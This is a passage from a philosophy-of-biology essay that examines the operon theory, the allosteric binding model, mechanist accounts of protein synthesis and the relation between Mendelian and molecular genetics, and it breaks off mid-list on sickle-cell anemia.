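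Some of these details date from after 1961. Lewis points out that Jacob and Monod offered two versions of the theory, with the repressor acting on DNA in one and on messenger RNA in the other, and that they preferred the RNA version, which turned out to be wrong. The theory also did not explain Monod's 1940 observation that bacteria given both glucose and lactose use up the glucose first. They do this even though the lactose has already removed the repressor. Biologists could explain this only after they found a second control, a protein that helps switch the operon on when glucose is scarce.

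But the theory accounted very well for the mutants. Suppose a cell has two copies of the whole system, and one of them carries a mutation:

| Mutation in one copy | What the cell does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *i*⁻: no working repressor | Makes the enzymes only with an inducer, as usual | Repressor from the other copy blocks both operators |
| *i*ˢ: repressor cannot bind the inducer | Makes no enzymes, even with an inducer | The altered repressor stays on both operators |
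| *o*ᶜ: repressor cannot hold on to the operator | Makes enzymes from this copy all the time, and from the other only with an inducer | An operator affects only the genes next to it |

Monod's group worked out what *i*ˢ mutants should be like before it had any, and then found two with exactly those properties.

### What the repressor is made of

None of these crosses showed what kind of molecule the repressor was. Jacob and Monod at first leaned toward RNA. According to *Repressor and Its Action*, they relied on reports that cells keep making the repressor when inhibitors block protein synthesis. RNA could also find the operator easily by pairing with its DNA. But the repressor must also bind a small molecule such as a galactoside, and Monod later argued that probably only a protein can do this so selectively.

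The division of labor between genetics and biochemistry was less clear than Darden and Maull suggest. They treat the nature of the repressor as a question that genetics raised and only biochemistry could answer. This is true of the genetic studies behind the 1961 theory, but a year before anyone isolated the repressor, Suzanne Bourgeois, Melvin Cohn and Leslie Orgel answered the question largely by studying mutants. Some mutations put a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so the cell makes only part of the protein. Other mutations, called suppressors, make the cell read through the stop signal. Bourgeois and her colleagues found *i*⁻ mutants that suppressors could repair, so the product of *i* had to be a protein. Their method was genetic, but it depended on biochemical knowledge of how cells make proteins.

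The repressor was difficult to isolate. Researchers can detect an enzyme by the reaction it speeds up, but the repressor doesn't speed up any reaction, and cells contain very little of it. Mark Ptashne was trying to isolate the repressor of a virus at the same time, and he gave these two reasons for others' failure in his interview with Gitschier, *Irrepressible*.

Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in 1966 by testing for inducer binding, the one ability that the theory required the repressor to have and that they could measure in a test tube. They used radioactive IPTG, a synthetic inducer that the cell does not break down. They put a concentrated bacterial extract into a bag whose membrane lets IPTG through but holds proteins back, and left the bag in a solution of IPTG. If a protein in the extract bound IPTG, more radioactivity would collect inside the bag than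 outside. They could then divide the extract into fractions and keep those that bound the most.

According to EcoliWiki's *Number of molecules per cell*, they estimated from the yield that a cell contains 8 to 12 repressor molecules, each made of four subunits. Lewis puts the repressor at less than 0.002 percent of the cell's protein. *Mutants that make more lac repressor* (Muller-Hill, Crapo and Gilbert, 1968) described strains that produce larger amounts, and such strains made later work easier.

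The IPTG-binding protein was absent or did not work properly in strains with a defective *i* gene, which was evidence that it was the repressor. IPTG binding alone did not prove this, because the permease also binds galactosides. Gilbert and Müller-Hill then showed that the repressor binds to the operator. When they spun a mixture of radioactive repressor and DNA in a centrifuge, the repressor traveled with DNA that contained the lactose operator, but not if the operator had an *o*ᶜ mutation or if they added an inducer.

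### From the missing repressor to a theory of shapes

In the five years between the operon theory and the isolation of the repressor, nobody could directly study how an inducer weakens the repressor's binding to the operator. The inducer was known to act almost instantly and reversibly, and to remain chemically unchanged. Monod recalled that he, Jacob and Changeux first became interested in certain enzymes because those enzymes might provide a model for the inducer's action. A cell can switch off such an enzyme with a substance that looks nothing like the molecules the enzyme works on. One example is threonine deaminase, the first enzyme in the pathway by which *E. coli* makes the amino acid isoleucine. Isoleucine inhibits the enzyme when there is enough of it.

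Monod and his colleagues proposed that the inhibitor binds to the enzyme at a site separate from the active site and changes the protein's shape, which affects the active site. They called such effects allosteric. A repressor could work in the same way, with one site for the inducer and another for the operator.

Darden and Maull attribute these questions to the long failure to isolate the repressor. Monod's lecture supports them, but there were other reasons. Buc (2015), in *A faith in the coherence of the living world*, used Monod's manuscripts and letters to trace the history of the allosteric theory. Changeux began working on threonine deaminase in 1959, before the operon theory was complete. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was at least as important, because physical chemists had measured its behavior for decades. In 1962 Max Perutz told Monod that two marked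 points on the molecule moved 20 percent closer together when it took up oxygen, which was direct evidence that a protein changes shape when it binds another molecule.

The idea of allosteric effects was so flexible that it could explain almost anything, and Monod agreed with a friend who called it the most decadent theory in biology. The 1965 model was much more specific. It makes four assumptions:

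- The protein consists of several identical subunits.
- They are arranged symmetrically, so that all of them are in equivalent positions.
- The protein can take at least two shapes.
- When it changes shape, it keeps its symmetry, so all the subunits change together.

### The saturation formula

In the simplest case, the protein has two shapes, called T and R, and each subunit has one site for a small molecule, the ligand. The fraction of all sites that hold a ligand, Y, is

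Y = [α(1 + α)ⁿ⁻¹ + Lcα(1 + cα)ⁿ⁻¹] / [(1 + α)ⁿ + L(1 + cα)ⁿ]

where

- n is the number of sites on each protein molecule.
- L is the number of molecules in shape T for every molecule in shape R when no ligand is present.
- α is the concentration of free ligand divided by K_R, the concentration at which half the sites would be full if every molecule had shape R.
- c is K_R divided by K_T, the corresponding concentration for shape T. If c is less than 1, the ligand binds more tightly to R.

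The formula is easiest to follow when c = 0, which means that the ligand binds only to R. Start with one empty R molecule and L molecules of T. At equilibrium, a site on an R molecule is full α times as often as it is empty, so each site contributes a factor of 1 + α, and the total amount of R is (1 + α)ⁿ. In R, a fraction α/(1 + α) of the sites is full. The sites on T are all empty. This gives

Y = α(1 + α)ⁿ⁻¹ / [L + (1 + α)ⁿ]

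When n = 4 and L = 1000, the formula gives 1 × 2³ / (1000 + 2⁴) = 8/1016, or about 0.008, at α = 1. At α = 5 it gives 1080/2296, or about 0.47, and at α = 10 it gives 13,310/15,641, or about 0.85. In simple binding, where every site is always available and independent of the others, Y = α/(1 + α).

| α | Two-shape model | Simple binding | Molecules in T for each one in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 62.5 |
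| 5 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The simple curve is steepest at the start and gradually flattens. The curve of the two-shape model is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off again, like a stretched S. It starts almost flat because, with little ligand, nearly all the protein is in T and cannot bind any, as the last column shows. It then climbs steeply because each ligand that binds holds a whole molecule in R, which keeps its three other sites available. Biochemists call such binding cooperative. *Cooperative Binding* (Stefan and Le Novère, 2013) defines it as binding in which the number of occupied sites is not proportional to the ligand's concentration, but by that wording even the simple curve would qualify, since it flattens out.

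A cell can use a protein with an S-shaped binding curve as a switch. Raising saturation from 10 to 90 percent takes 81 times as much ligand with simple binding, but only about five times as much with the two-shape model in this example.

The S shape depends on subunits changing together. With only one site (n = 1), the formula for c = 0 becomes α/(1 + L + α). This is a simple binding curve for any L, and a larger L only raises the concentration needed for half saturation.

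The same reasoning applies to the lactose repressor, although the numbers in the example are not its own. *In vitro transcription accurately predicts lac repressor phenotype in vivo* treats the repressor as a protein with two shapes, one that binds the operator tightly and one that binds it weakly. Inducers shift the balance toward the weakly binding shape. Lewis reports that IPTG weakens the repressor's binding to the operator about a thousandfold, and that the amount of repressor on the operator follows an S-shaped curve as the inducer increases. In *Crystal Structure of the Lactose Operon Repressor and Its Complexes with DNA*, Lewis, Chang and colleagues determined the structures of the repressor alone, with IPTG, and with operator DNA, which showed the induced and repressed shapes. The role of symmetry in the 1965 model is less well supported. Monod thought symmetrical arrangements might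 be more stable in general, but Buc writes that this had no justification and that the equations do not strictly need symmetry.

### Are these theories reductions?

The allosteric theory derives a measurable binding curve from premises about a protein's shapes and the ordinary laws of chemical equilibrium. Since Nagel's model also covers experimental laws, a follower of Nagel can claim the derivation of hemoglobin's S-shaped curve as a reduction. The bridge law would link the activity biochemists measure to the fraction of binding sites that are full, or to the fraction of molecules in one of the two shapes.

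I think this claim is correct but narrow. In 1965 nobody could calculate L or c from the structure of a protein. Researchers had to choose values that made the formula fit the measurements, so each derivation relied partly on the data it was meant to explain. The formula also does not yield a theory of biochemistry. It does not imply, for example, that isoleucine should inhibit threonine deaminase. Monod emphasized that such a connection depends on the structure of the protein rather than on the chemistry of the molecules it binds, and that evolution could therefore connect almost any substance with almost any reaction. The structure of the protein is a chemical fact too, so a defender of reduction can in principle include it among the premises. But the premises would then be a long list of particular proteins, each with its own evolutionary history, rather than a small set of laws.

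Given what the repressor and the operator do, the operon theory also lets one deduce how each mutant in the table above will behave. But these deductions do not give the reductionist a single bridge law for "dominant", even within one small stretch of bacterial DNA, because biochemistry explains dominance there in three different ways. The normal *i*⁺ is dominant over *i*⁻ because its repressor reaches both operators. The mutant *i*ˢ is dominant over *i*⁺ because its repressor always stays bound. The mutant *o*ᶜ is dominant over the normal operator because nothing can block the genes beside it.

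The premises are not purely biochemical either. Jacob and Monod identified the operator by its effects in crosses, years before anyone knew its chemical sequence. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, who studied the case in detail, concluded that they used biological and chemical ideas together, and that reduction was peripheral to the development of molecular biology.

Darden and Maull guessed that these theories look more like reductions than the chromosome theory does because they are causal. In the operon theory, biochemical causes have genetic effects, and in the allosteric theory, a change in a protein's structure changes its activity. A causal explanation does resemble a deduction from a more basic science. But part-whole relations can also look reductive, as in Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy. Causation in the operon theory also runs in both directions, since the *i* gene determines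 the repressor, and the repressor determines whether the cell uses other genes.

A simpler explanation is that in both causal cases, one field is closer to physics than the other, and people expect reductions to run toward physics. Genetics and cytology, by contrast, were both biological, and neither seemed more basic. Darden and Maull's three examples cannot show which explanation is right. Deciding between the explanations would require a causal theory that connects two equally basic fields, or a part-whole theory that connects biology with chemistry.

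## Protein synthesis and the mechanist account of explanation

The operon theory explains when a bacterium makes an enzyme, but it assumes that the cell can make proteins. Between about 1950 and the early 1960s, biochemists and molecular biologists worked out how cells do this. Darden and Maull could have treated the result as another interfield theory, but Darden later turned from theories to mechanisms. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argued that molecular biologists and neurobiologists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. Protein synthesis was their main historical example.

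### The definition of a mechanism

Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to termination conditions. The modern account of protein synthesis illustrates each part of this definition. Proteins are made from twenty standard kinds of amino acid. DNA contains four kinds of chemical unit called bases (A, C, G and T), and their order in a gene determines the order of the amino acids. RNA has the base U in place of T.

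1. The cell copies the gene's sequence of bases into messenger RNA.
2. Enzymes attach amino acids to small RNA molecules called transfer RNAs, with a different kind of transfer RNA for each amino acid. The energy comes from ATP, the molecule that powers much of a cell's chemistry.
3. The messenger binds to a ribosome, a particle made of RNA and protein.
4. Three bases of a transfer RNA form hydrogen bonds with three bases of the messenger. These are weak attractions, and they normally pair A with U and C with G.
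5. The ribosome holds the new amino acid next to the growing chain, and the two join by a covalent bond, which is much stronger.
6. The ribosome moves on to the next three bases, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until the chain is complete.

| Part of the definition | What it means | In protein synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | The things that take part, with their properties | DNA, RNAs, amino acids, enzymes, ribosomes |
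| Activities | What the entities do to produce change | Copying, attaching, bonding |
| Organization | The position and orientation of the entities, and the order and timing of the activities | The ribosome holds two amino acids close enough to join |
| Set-up conditions | The idealized starting point | A gene, free amino acids, ATP and the rest of the machinery |
| Termination conditions | The end point that scientists want to explain | A finished protein |

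Machamer and colleagues avoid calling the set-up conditions "inputs", because most of them, such as the structure of the ribosome, are parts of the mechanism. They also require productive continuity, which means that each stage brings about the next. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. An arrow that nobody can explain leaves a gap, even if B always follows A.

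Machamer and colleagues hold that entities and activities depend on each other. Two bases can form hydrogen bonds, for example, because of their shapes and weak electric charges. Many philosophers would instead recognize only entities and their properties, and treat an activity as a capacity that an entity has. Machamer and colleagues reply that one cannot know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without first knowing that it relieves them. They also reject the opposite view, that entities are really processes, because every activity they know of in these sciences is the activity of some entity.

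### Rival definitions

The philosopher Stuart Glennan wrote in 1996 that the parts of a mechanism interact according to direct causal laws. By 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), he had replaced these laws with "change-relating generalizations", which describe how a change in one part goes with a change in another. In 2005 William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization.

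All these definitions include a phenomenon, parts, causes and organization, and many mechanists now regard them as differences of emphasis. They still give different answers in some cases:

- Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to work in the same way always or for the most part. Some critics argued that this rules out natural selection, because the history of life might turn out differently if it ran again. Other mechanists, Glennan among them, see no difficulty in calling a sequence of events that happens only once a mechanism.
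- A set-up and a termination condition suit the making of a protein, which has a clear end. They suit the control of body temperature less well, because that mechanism maintains a state and has no last stage.
- Bechtel and Abrahamsen's mention of a function seems to exclude mechanisms that serve no purpose.
- For Machamer and colleagues, an activity such as bonding or pushing links one stage to the next. Glennan's later definition asks only for a reliable generalization about what changes what.

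The last difference matters most for explanation. A biologist may know that changing one base in a gene changes one amino acid in the protein without knowing how. This relation would be a link in Glennan's sense, but Machamer and colleagues would consider the explanation incomplete.

### Do mechanisms need laws?

Kenneth Schaffner, who had studied the operon case in detail, followed the philosopher J. L. Mackie in arguing that any talk of causal mechanisms presupposes more fundamental "laws of working".

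Machamer and colleagues give three answers. First, biologists in these fields seldom have such laws. Ohm's law describes part of how nerve cells send signals, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Second, activities have the features that philosophers valued in laws. They are regular, not by accident, and they support claims about what would happen in other circumstances. A biologist can say that if a certain base in a gene were different and synthesis went on as usual, the cell would make an enzyme that binds its target more tightly. Third, they argue that once the activity accounts for all this, adding a law behind it explains nothing more.

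The second answer is a large concession to Schaffner. Machamer and colleagues say that a mechanism acts in the same way under the same conditions, and they acknowledge that this is what Schaffner calls one type of universal generalization. "A pairs with U" is such a generalization, and nobody could explain protein synthesis without it. The remaining dispute is over whether such a statement should be called a law, and whether the statement or the pairing itself explains protein synthesis.

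Other critics object that Machamer and colleagues never say what an activity is, and so cannot properly distinguish activities from correlations. Defenders reply that scientists, not philosophers, should say which activities exist. This reply is reasonable for hydrogen bonding, which chemists can measure independently of protein synthesis, but it is less helpful in a young science that has no agreed list of activities.

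### Where explanations stop, and where they have gaps

Biologists explain how amino acids get into the right order by pointing to hydrogen bonds. They do not usually go on to explain hydrogen bonds by quantum mechanics. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out: each field stops at components that it takes as given, and the stopping point can change over time. In molecular biology and molecular neurobiology they find four kinds of activity at the bottom:

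- geometrico-mechanical activities, such as fitting, turning and pushing
- electro-chemical activities, such as attracting, repelling and bonding
- energetic activities, such as the diffusion of a substance across a membrane
- electro-magnetic activities, such as the conduction of impulses along a nerve

A mechanism schema is an abstract description that omits details biologists can supply, whereas a mechanism sketch has gaps or black boxes that nobody can yet fill. James Watson's diagram DNA → RNA → protein became a schema because a biologist can put in the bases of a particular gene and predict the amino acids of its protein. A schema can be very abstract and still apply to few cases. The schema for some viruses, RNA → protein, is no more detailed than Watson's but covers far fewer organisms. In the early 1950s, every description of protein synthesis was either a sketch or incorrect.

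### Zamecnik's energy and Watson's holes

Paul Zamecnik's laboratory at Harvard studied protein synthesis outside living cells. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, describes how Philip Siekevitz, who worked there, broke up rat liver cells, separated their contents in a centrifuge and added a radioactive amino acid. No single fraction could build the amino acid into protein. Synthesis resumed when he combined the liquid part of the cells with the microsomes, small particles that contain the ribosomes, and it also required ATP.

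In Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of these findings, ATP activates the amino acids, and the microsomes then join them into protein. The diagram omits RNA, although biochemists knew that microsomes contain it. It also shows no step that puts the amino acids in order, because the group knew of none. Yet Zamecnik recalled in a 1999 letter that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role, and Frederick Sanger had shown by 1949 that the amino acids in proteins do not follow a simple repeating pattern.

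In 1953, the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped holes in the DNA double helix, with a base at each corner. Two of the four bases were a pair, so either one determined the other, which left 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible arrangements. If mirror images count as the same hole, there are ten combinations of the two unpaired bases and two kinds of pair. That gives 10 × 2 = 20 kinds of hole, the same as the number of standard amino acids.

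Watson knew of biochemical evidence that proteins form in association with RNA rather than directly on DNA, so he moved the holes from DNA to RNA. In his 1954 diagram, DNA gives rise to RNA, and the bases of the RNA form a row of differently shaped holes. Each amino acid falls into the hole that fits it, and neighboring amino acids then bond. The ordering of the amino acids is thus a geometrico-mechanical activity, and their bonding is an electro-chemical one.

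Machamer and colleagues call Zamecnik's diagram an incomplete sketch, and Watson's a plausible schema that turned out to be wrong. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann 2015) also classifies Gamow's holes and the other coding schemes of the 1950s as sketches, which explained how nucleic acids might order amino acids. Gamow never specified how an amino acid would recognize its hole. The distinction between schema and sketch is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. The gap in Zamecnik's diagram was visible to anyone who asked how amino acids were ordered, but "fits into" looked like a real activity until someone examined the chemistry.

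### Two objections to the holes

Francis Crick examined the chemistry in early 1955, in a note for a small circle of scientists working on the coding problem. He found nothing on DNA or RNA that matched the amino acids. Valine, leucine and isoleucine, for example, differ only slightly in their oily side chains, and a nucleic acid has no oily surfaces shaped to tell them apart. He also objected that neighboring holes in Gamow's scheme shared a base pair, which limited the amino acids that could stand next to each other. The few protein sequences Sanger determined did not seem to show any such limit.

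In 1958, Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin provided a different kind of evidence. They found that ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of a cell's RNA, is much the same across species, even though DNA differs greatly. If ribosomal RNA contained the holes, it should have differed greatly between species with very different genes and proteins.

Machamer and colleagues describe this as a similarity in the sequence of bases, but nobody could yet read such long sequences. Belozersky and Spirin compared the proportions of the four bases. Two RNAs can have the same proportions in a different order, and so could have different holes, which means the finding did not disprove the holes outright. But a template copied from DNA should have had proportions that varied with the DNA's, and the proportions in this RNA hardly changed when the DNA's did.

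Crick's objection applied to holes in any nucleic acid, while Belozersky and Spirin's result counted against ribosomal RNA as the template, whatever activity put the amino acids in order. Biologists therefore had to replace both the activity (amino acids fitting into holes) and the entity (ribosomal RNA).

### Adaptors and transfer RNA

*On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (Crick, 1955) proposed hydrogen bonding as the activity. Because nucleic acids can recognize each other by base pairing but cannot recognize amino acids, Crick suggested that an enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small "adaptor" molecule, which then forms hydrogen bonds with the template. There would be about twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes.

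Few people took up the adaptor hypothesis. Watson wrote back that he disliked adaptors. Sydney Brenner, who had named the hypothesis, recalled almost sixty years later that biochemists dismissed it because they thought they would already have found the twenty enzymes it required.

Zamecnik and his colleague Mahlon Hoagland were finding them, without knowing of Crick's idea. They discovered two reactions:

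amino acid + ATP → activated amino acid + pyrophosphate

activated amino acid + transfer RNA → amino acid on transfer RNA + AMP

Hoagland tested whether transfer RNA passes its amino acid on to the protein. He loaded the RNA with radioactive amino acid, removed the free amino acid and the ATP, and mixed the RNA with microsomes and a large excess of the same amino acid in non-radioactive form. If the radioactive amino acid had first come loose from the RNA, the non-radioactive form would have greatly diluted it, and little radioactivity would have reached the protein. Most of the radioactivity did reach the protein, so the transfer was direct.

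Watson told Hoagland about the adaptor hypothesis in late 1956, and Hoagland saw at once that it explained his results. Crick was slower to agree, because he had imagined adaptors of about three units and transfer RNA appeared to have about sixty. He thought enzymes must cut it into smaller adaptors, and the Harvard group searched for the pieces until 1960 without finding any.

Machamer and colleagues use Crick's reasoning to show that knowledge of an activity can guide the search for an entity. Crick could infer from such knowledge that the adaptor should be able to pair bases, but not what the whole molecule would be like. Fry finds no sign that anyone set out to test the adaptor hypothesis by experiment, so it contributed little to the discovery of transfer RNA, though it made sense of the discovery afterwards.

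### The poly-U experiment

The template turned out to be messenger RNA, which was hard to detect because it is scarce and short-lived. If ribosomes will work with any messenger, an experimenter should be able to choose the protein they make by giving them an artificial one. Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) reported such an experiment in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*.

They ground up *E. coli*, removed the debris, destroyed the DNA with an enzyme and incubated the extract until it made little protein by itself. They then added various synthetic RNAs and radioactive phenylalanine, an amino acid. One of the RNAs, poly-U, contained only the base U. The table gives the radioactivity they found in the protein, in counts per minute per milligram.

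| RNA added | Radioactivity in protein |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Poly-U | 39,800 |
| Poly-A | 50 |
| Poly-C | 38 |
| Random mixture of A and U | 53 |
| Poly-U with twice as much poly-A | 60 |

Poly-U increased the uptake of phenylalanine about 900-fold, and the other RNAs had no real effect. In a second set of tests, the full mixture with poly-U gave 29,500 counts, compared with 52 without ribosomes and 83 without an energy supply. Poly-U had little effect on the seventeen other amino acids tested. The product also dissolved in the same unusual solvent as a pure chain of phenylalanine.

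Another of Nirenberg and Matthaei's results bears on the objection from ribosomal RNA. With bacterial ribosomes, RNA from tobacco mosaic virus raised the uptake of amino acids from 42 counts to 872, while the same weight of *E. coli* ribosomal RNA raised it only to 75. They inferred that most ribosomal RNA may not serve as a template.

The experiment showed that the bases of the added RNA determine which amino acid enters the protein, but not how they do so. Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know how many U's stand for one phenylalanine, and the main result does not distinguish hydrogen bonding from other forms of recognition. The last row of the table hints at hydrogen bonding. Poly-A and poly-U wind together into a triple-stranded helix, in which the bases of poly-U are already bonded. This should block a template that works by hydrogen bonding, although winding the strands together might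 also spoil shaped holes.

"Poly-U yields phenylalanine" was already a satisfactory link by Glennan's later definition, because changing the RNA reliably changed the product. Machamer and colleagues would also ask what activity produced the change, which biologists learned from work on adaptors and transfer RNA. Their account better describes what biologists still wanted to know in 1961. But the experiment was convincing without any knowledge of the activity, so biologists can establish that a cause is real before they know how it works.

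### Strategies for discovering mechanisms

Darden and Craver (2002), in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, drew two methods of reasoning from this history, schema instantiation and forward and backward chaining. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, added modular subassembly. As procedures, they run roughly as follows:

- Schema instantiation: choose an abstract description of a type of mechanism, list the roles it contains, and look for entities and activities to fill them. An empty role shows where more work is needed.
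- Modular subassembly: take groups of components that are known to work in other mechanisms, and combine them into a candidate for the new one.
- Forward and backward chaining: start from a stage that is already understood. Going forward, ask what its entities could do next, given their properties. Going backward, ask what must have come just before.

Biochemists had a schema for reactions that need energy, in which enzymes use the energy to turn the starting materials into a high-energy intermediate, which then forms the product. Applied to protein synthesis, the schema correctly suggested that amino acids are activated. But it had roles only for starting materials, intermediates, enzymes and products, so it had no place for a template. Watson's schema of DNA, RNA and protein included a template, but it gave RNA only one role, and biologists eventually needed three.

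Backward chaining from the finished protein led to the same intermediate. The protein is held together by strong bonds, which take energy to make, so something rich in energy should come just before them. Molecular biologists meanwhile reasoned forward from DNA, whose bases could determine the order of bases in RNA. Zamecnik compared the two efforts to building a railroad across a continent from both ends.

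Darden's example of modular subassembly comes from outside the history of protein synthesis. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which helped explain how certain viruses insert their genes into a host's DNA. Other researchers then built the enzyme into new hypotheses, including a 1988 proposal that bacteria can use reverse transcription to direct their own mutations, which later work disproved. Within the history of protein synthesis, Crick's adaptor hypothesis comes closest to the strategy. It combined a type of enzyme that biochemists knew well, one that recognizes a particular small molecule, with the base pairing of the double helix.

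Darden calls the strategies "compiled hindsight" and does not claim that the scientists consciously used them. The strategies can generate candidates, but scientists needed experiments to choose between them, and the experiments sometimes revealed one that nobody had suggested. Watson and Crick both reasoned forward from the structure of nucleic acids, but Watson arrived at holes and Crick at adaptors. Zamecnik and Hoagland reasoned backward from the protein, which gave them no reason to expect RNA, and they were surprised to find their activated amino acids attached to it.

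### Do explanations at several levels rule out deduction?

Machamer and colleagues conclude that deductive models of reduction, including Nagel's and Schaffner's, do not fit molecular biology or neuroscience. They point out that deriving one theory from another played little part in the cases they studied, as Schaffner himself admitted. They also point out that biologists built the account of protein synthesis piece by piece, while a deductive model describes a fixed relation between two theories. This second point is true of the history, but Nagel was describing finished theories, not how scientists arrive at them.

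Machamer and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that explanations in these sciences span several levels, with things at a lower level serving as working parts of a mechanism at a higher one. Their example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of nerve cells. When the voltage across the membrane changes, it repels a positively charged part of the protein, which turns and opens a pore. Sodium ions flow into the cell and change the voltage further. In their view, nobody can properly understand the channel without knowing its role in nerve impulses and in signals between cells. Since the higher level helps make the lower one intelligible, they conclude that an explanation cannot simply derive the higher from the lower.

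This does not follow. The description of how the channel opens mentions only charges, shapes and ions. A biologist who knows about nerve impulses can see why the channel is worth studying and which of its many properties matter, but the derivation need not include that knowledge among its premises. Nagel's model also involves both levels, because the higher-level law is the conclusion and the bridge laws contain terms from each. The example does not defeat the model, because it does not show that any premise about the higher level is indispensable.

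Protein synthesis provides a better argument against treating deduction as the whole of explanation. Someone who has only the genetic code, the table that matches groups of three bases to amino acids, can deduce a protein's sequence from its messenger RNA without ever having heard of transfer RNA. But the deduction does not explain why three U's yield phenylalanine. A follower of Nagel can fairly answer that the table is itself the law that needs deriving, and that the premises should describe the transfer RNAs and the enzymes that load them. But those premises describe the mechanism, so biologists had to discover it before anyone could carry out the reduction.

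## Mendelian genetics and molecular biology as connected mechanisms

Protein synthesis is one of several processes that link the genes of parents to the traits of their offspring. By the 1960s molecular biologists could also explain how cells copy DNA. Philosophers began to ask what this meant for Mendelian (or classical) genetics, which had explained inheritance for half a century without chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, Kenneth Schaffner claimed in 1969 that molecular genetics was reducing classical genetics in Nagel's sense, except that the molecular theory entails a corrected version of the classical one. David Hull replied that no suitable bridge laws could connect the terms of classical genetics with descriptions of DNA. Most philosophers who wrote on the subject agreed with Hull that this was not a reduction, but they disagreed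 about how the two theories were related.

### Extension, correction or new methods

Kitcher (1984) argues in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences* that molecular biology extends the explanations of classical genetics. He describes classical genetics as a way of solving problems rather than a set of laws. A geneticist assigns genes to the parents, uses the behavior of chromosomes to work out which genes the offspring can receive, and compares the expected traits with the observed ones. This reasoning needs premises about which genes produce which traits. Kitcher calls a newer theory that explains such a premise an explanatory extension of the older theory. But he denies that chemistry could improve the cytological explanation of independent assortment. He thinks it would only add "gory details", because that explanation doesn't depend on what chromosomes are made of.

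In *Reductionism in a Historical Science*, Alex Rosenberg (2001) agrees that Nagel's model of reduction does not work in biology, where there are almost no laws to derive. He sees the remaining dispute as whether explanations in terms of cells, organs or classical genes need molecular biology to complete or correct them, and he came to think that they do. In 1997 he wrote that knowing the structure of the genetic material helps geneticists see where Mendel's laws go wrong, and that classical genetics is useful but fundamentally flawed. The philosopher Tudor Baetu points out that classical geneticists had already corrected Mendel's laws themselves when they discovered linkage and crossing-over.

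Waters (2008), in *Beyond Theoretical Reduction and Layer-Cake Antireduction*, argues that reductionists and antireductionists both pay too much attention to theories, and that a change in methods of investigation is what transformed biology. Classical geneticists compared organisms that differed in one gene and looked for a difference in their traits. Their successors kept this strategy but no longer had to wait for a suitable mutant, because they could alter or silence a chosen stretch of DNA. This account describes the change in laboratory practice well, but it leaves open how the findings of the two fields fit together and whether they can conflict.

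### Darden's series of mechanisms

Lindley Darden proposed in 2005 that Mendelian genetics and molecular biology discovered "separate but serially connected mechanisms" (Darden 2006, *Relations Among Fields*). The mechanisms run at different times, and each has its own working entities, the things that act at that stage. If Darden is right, the two fields mostly describe different parts of a longer process, whereas Schaffner and many of his critics had assumed that both fields describe the same process, one coarsely and the other in detail.

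The three main parts of Darden's series are DNA replication, the behavior of chromosomes in meiosis (the cell divisions that produce germ cells), and gene expression, in which cells use genes to make proteins. The table follows the series from parents to offspring and adds fertilization and the growth of the embryo. A black box is a step that biologists knew must happen but could not explain.

| Stage | Working entities | What explains it | State of knowledge in 1920 |
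|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's cell copies its genes, with occasional errors (mutations) | The whole DNA double helix | DNA replication | Black box |
| Matching chromosomes pair up and exchange pieces | Chromosomes | Meiosis | Known in outline, though the physical exchange was a conjecture |
| The members of each pair go to different germ cells | Chromosomes | Meiosis | Explained |
| Egg and sperm join, which restores the pairs | Chromosomes | Fertilization | Explained |
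| The embryo's cells copy the genes each time they divide | The whole DNA double helix | DNA replication | Black box |
| Cells use the genes to make proteins | Segments of DNA, with RNA and ribosomes | Gene expression | Black box |
| Different genes are active in different cells, and traits develop | Segments of DNA and the molecules that regulate them | Gene regulation, together with the biology of development | Black box, and still only partly explained |

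A cross from Morgan's laboratory shows how much geneticists could do with only the middle of the table. Pure-bred red-eyed female flies mated with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. The eye-color gene is on the second chromosome, and each offspring got a copy of that chromosome with the red version from its mother and a copy with the purple version from its father. Geneticists had learned from other crosses that purple is recessive, so they could infer the adult's eye color from the genes present at fertilization without knowing what a gene was made of or how it affected the eye. They also took for granted that a male can pass the same gene to hundreds of offspring, which requires some way of copying it.

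Geneticists knew about these gaps. Hermann Muller, a former student of Morgan's, thought the central problem was how a mutated gene can lose its normal function and still copy itself. He had produced many such genes by bombarding flies with X-rays, even though one would expect a damaged molecule to copy badly. In a 1936 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, Muller called the geneticist "helpless to analyse these properties further" and asked physicists and chemists to volunteer.

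Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, distinguishes a black box, whose function is unknown, from a gray box, whose function biologists know or suspect without knowing what carries it out. Gene copying was a gray box in 1920. Geneticists could say that the mechanism must reproduce a gene accurately, including any mutation in it. The double helix met this requirement because its strands can serve as templates whatever their sequence of bases. A cell therefore copies a mutated gene as faithfully as a normal one, which solves Muller's puzzle.

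Sickle-cell anemia shows what it takes to fill the boxes at the end of the series. Classical genetics supplied the rule that people with two copies of the mutated gene have the disease, while those with one copy are healthy. Kitcher describes the molecular explanation:

1. One base in the gene differs from the normal version.
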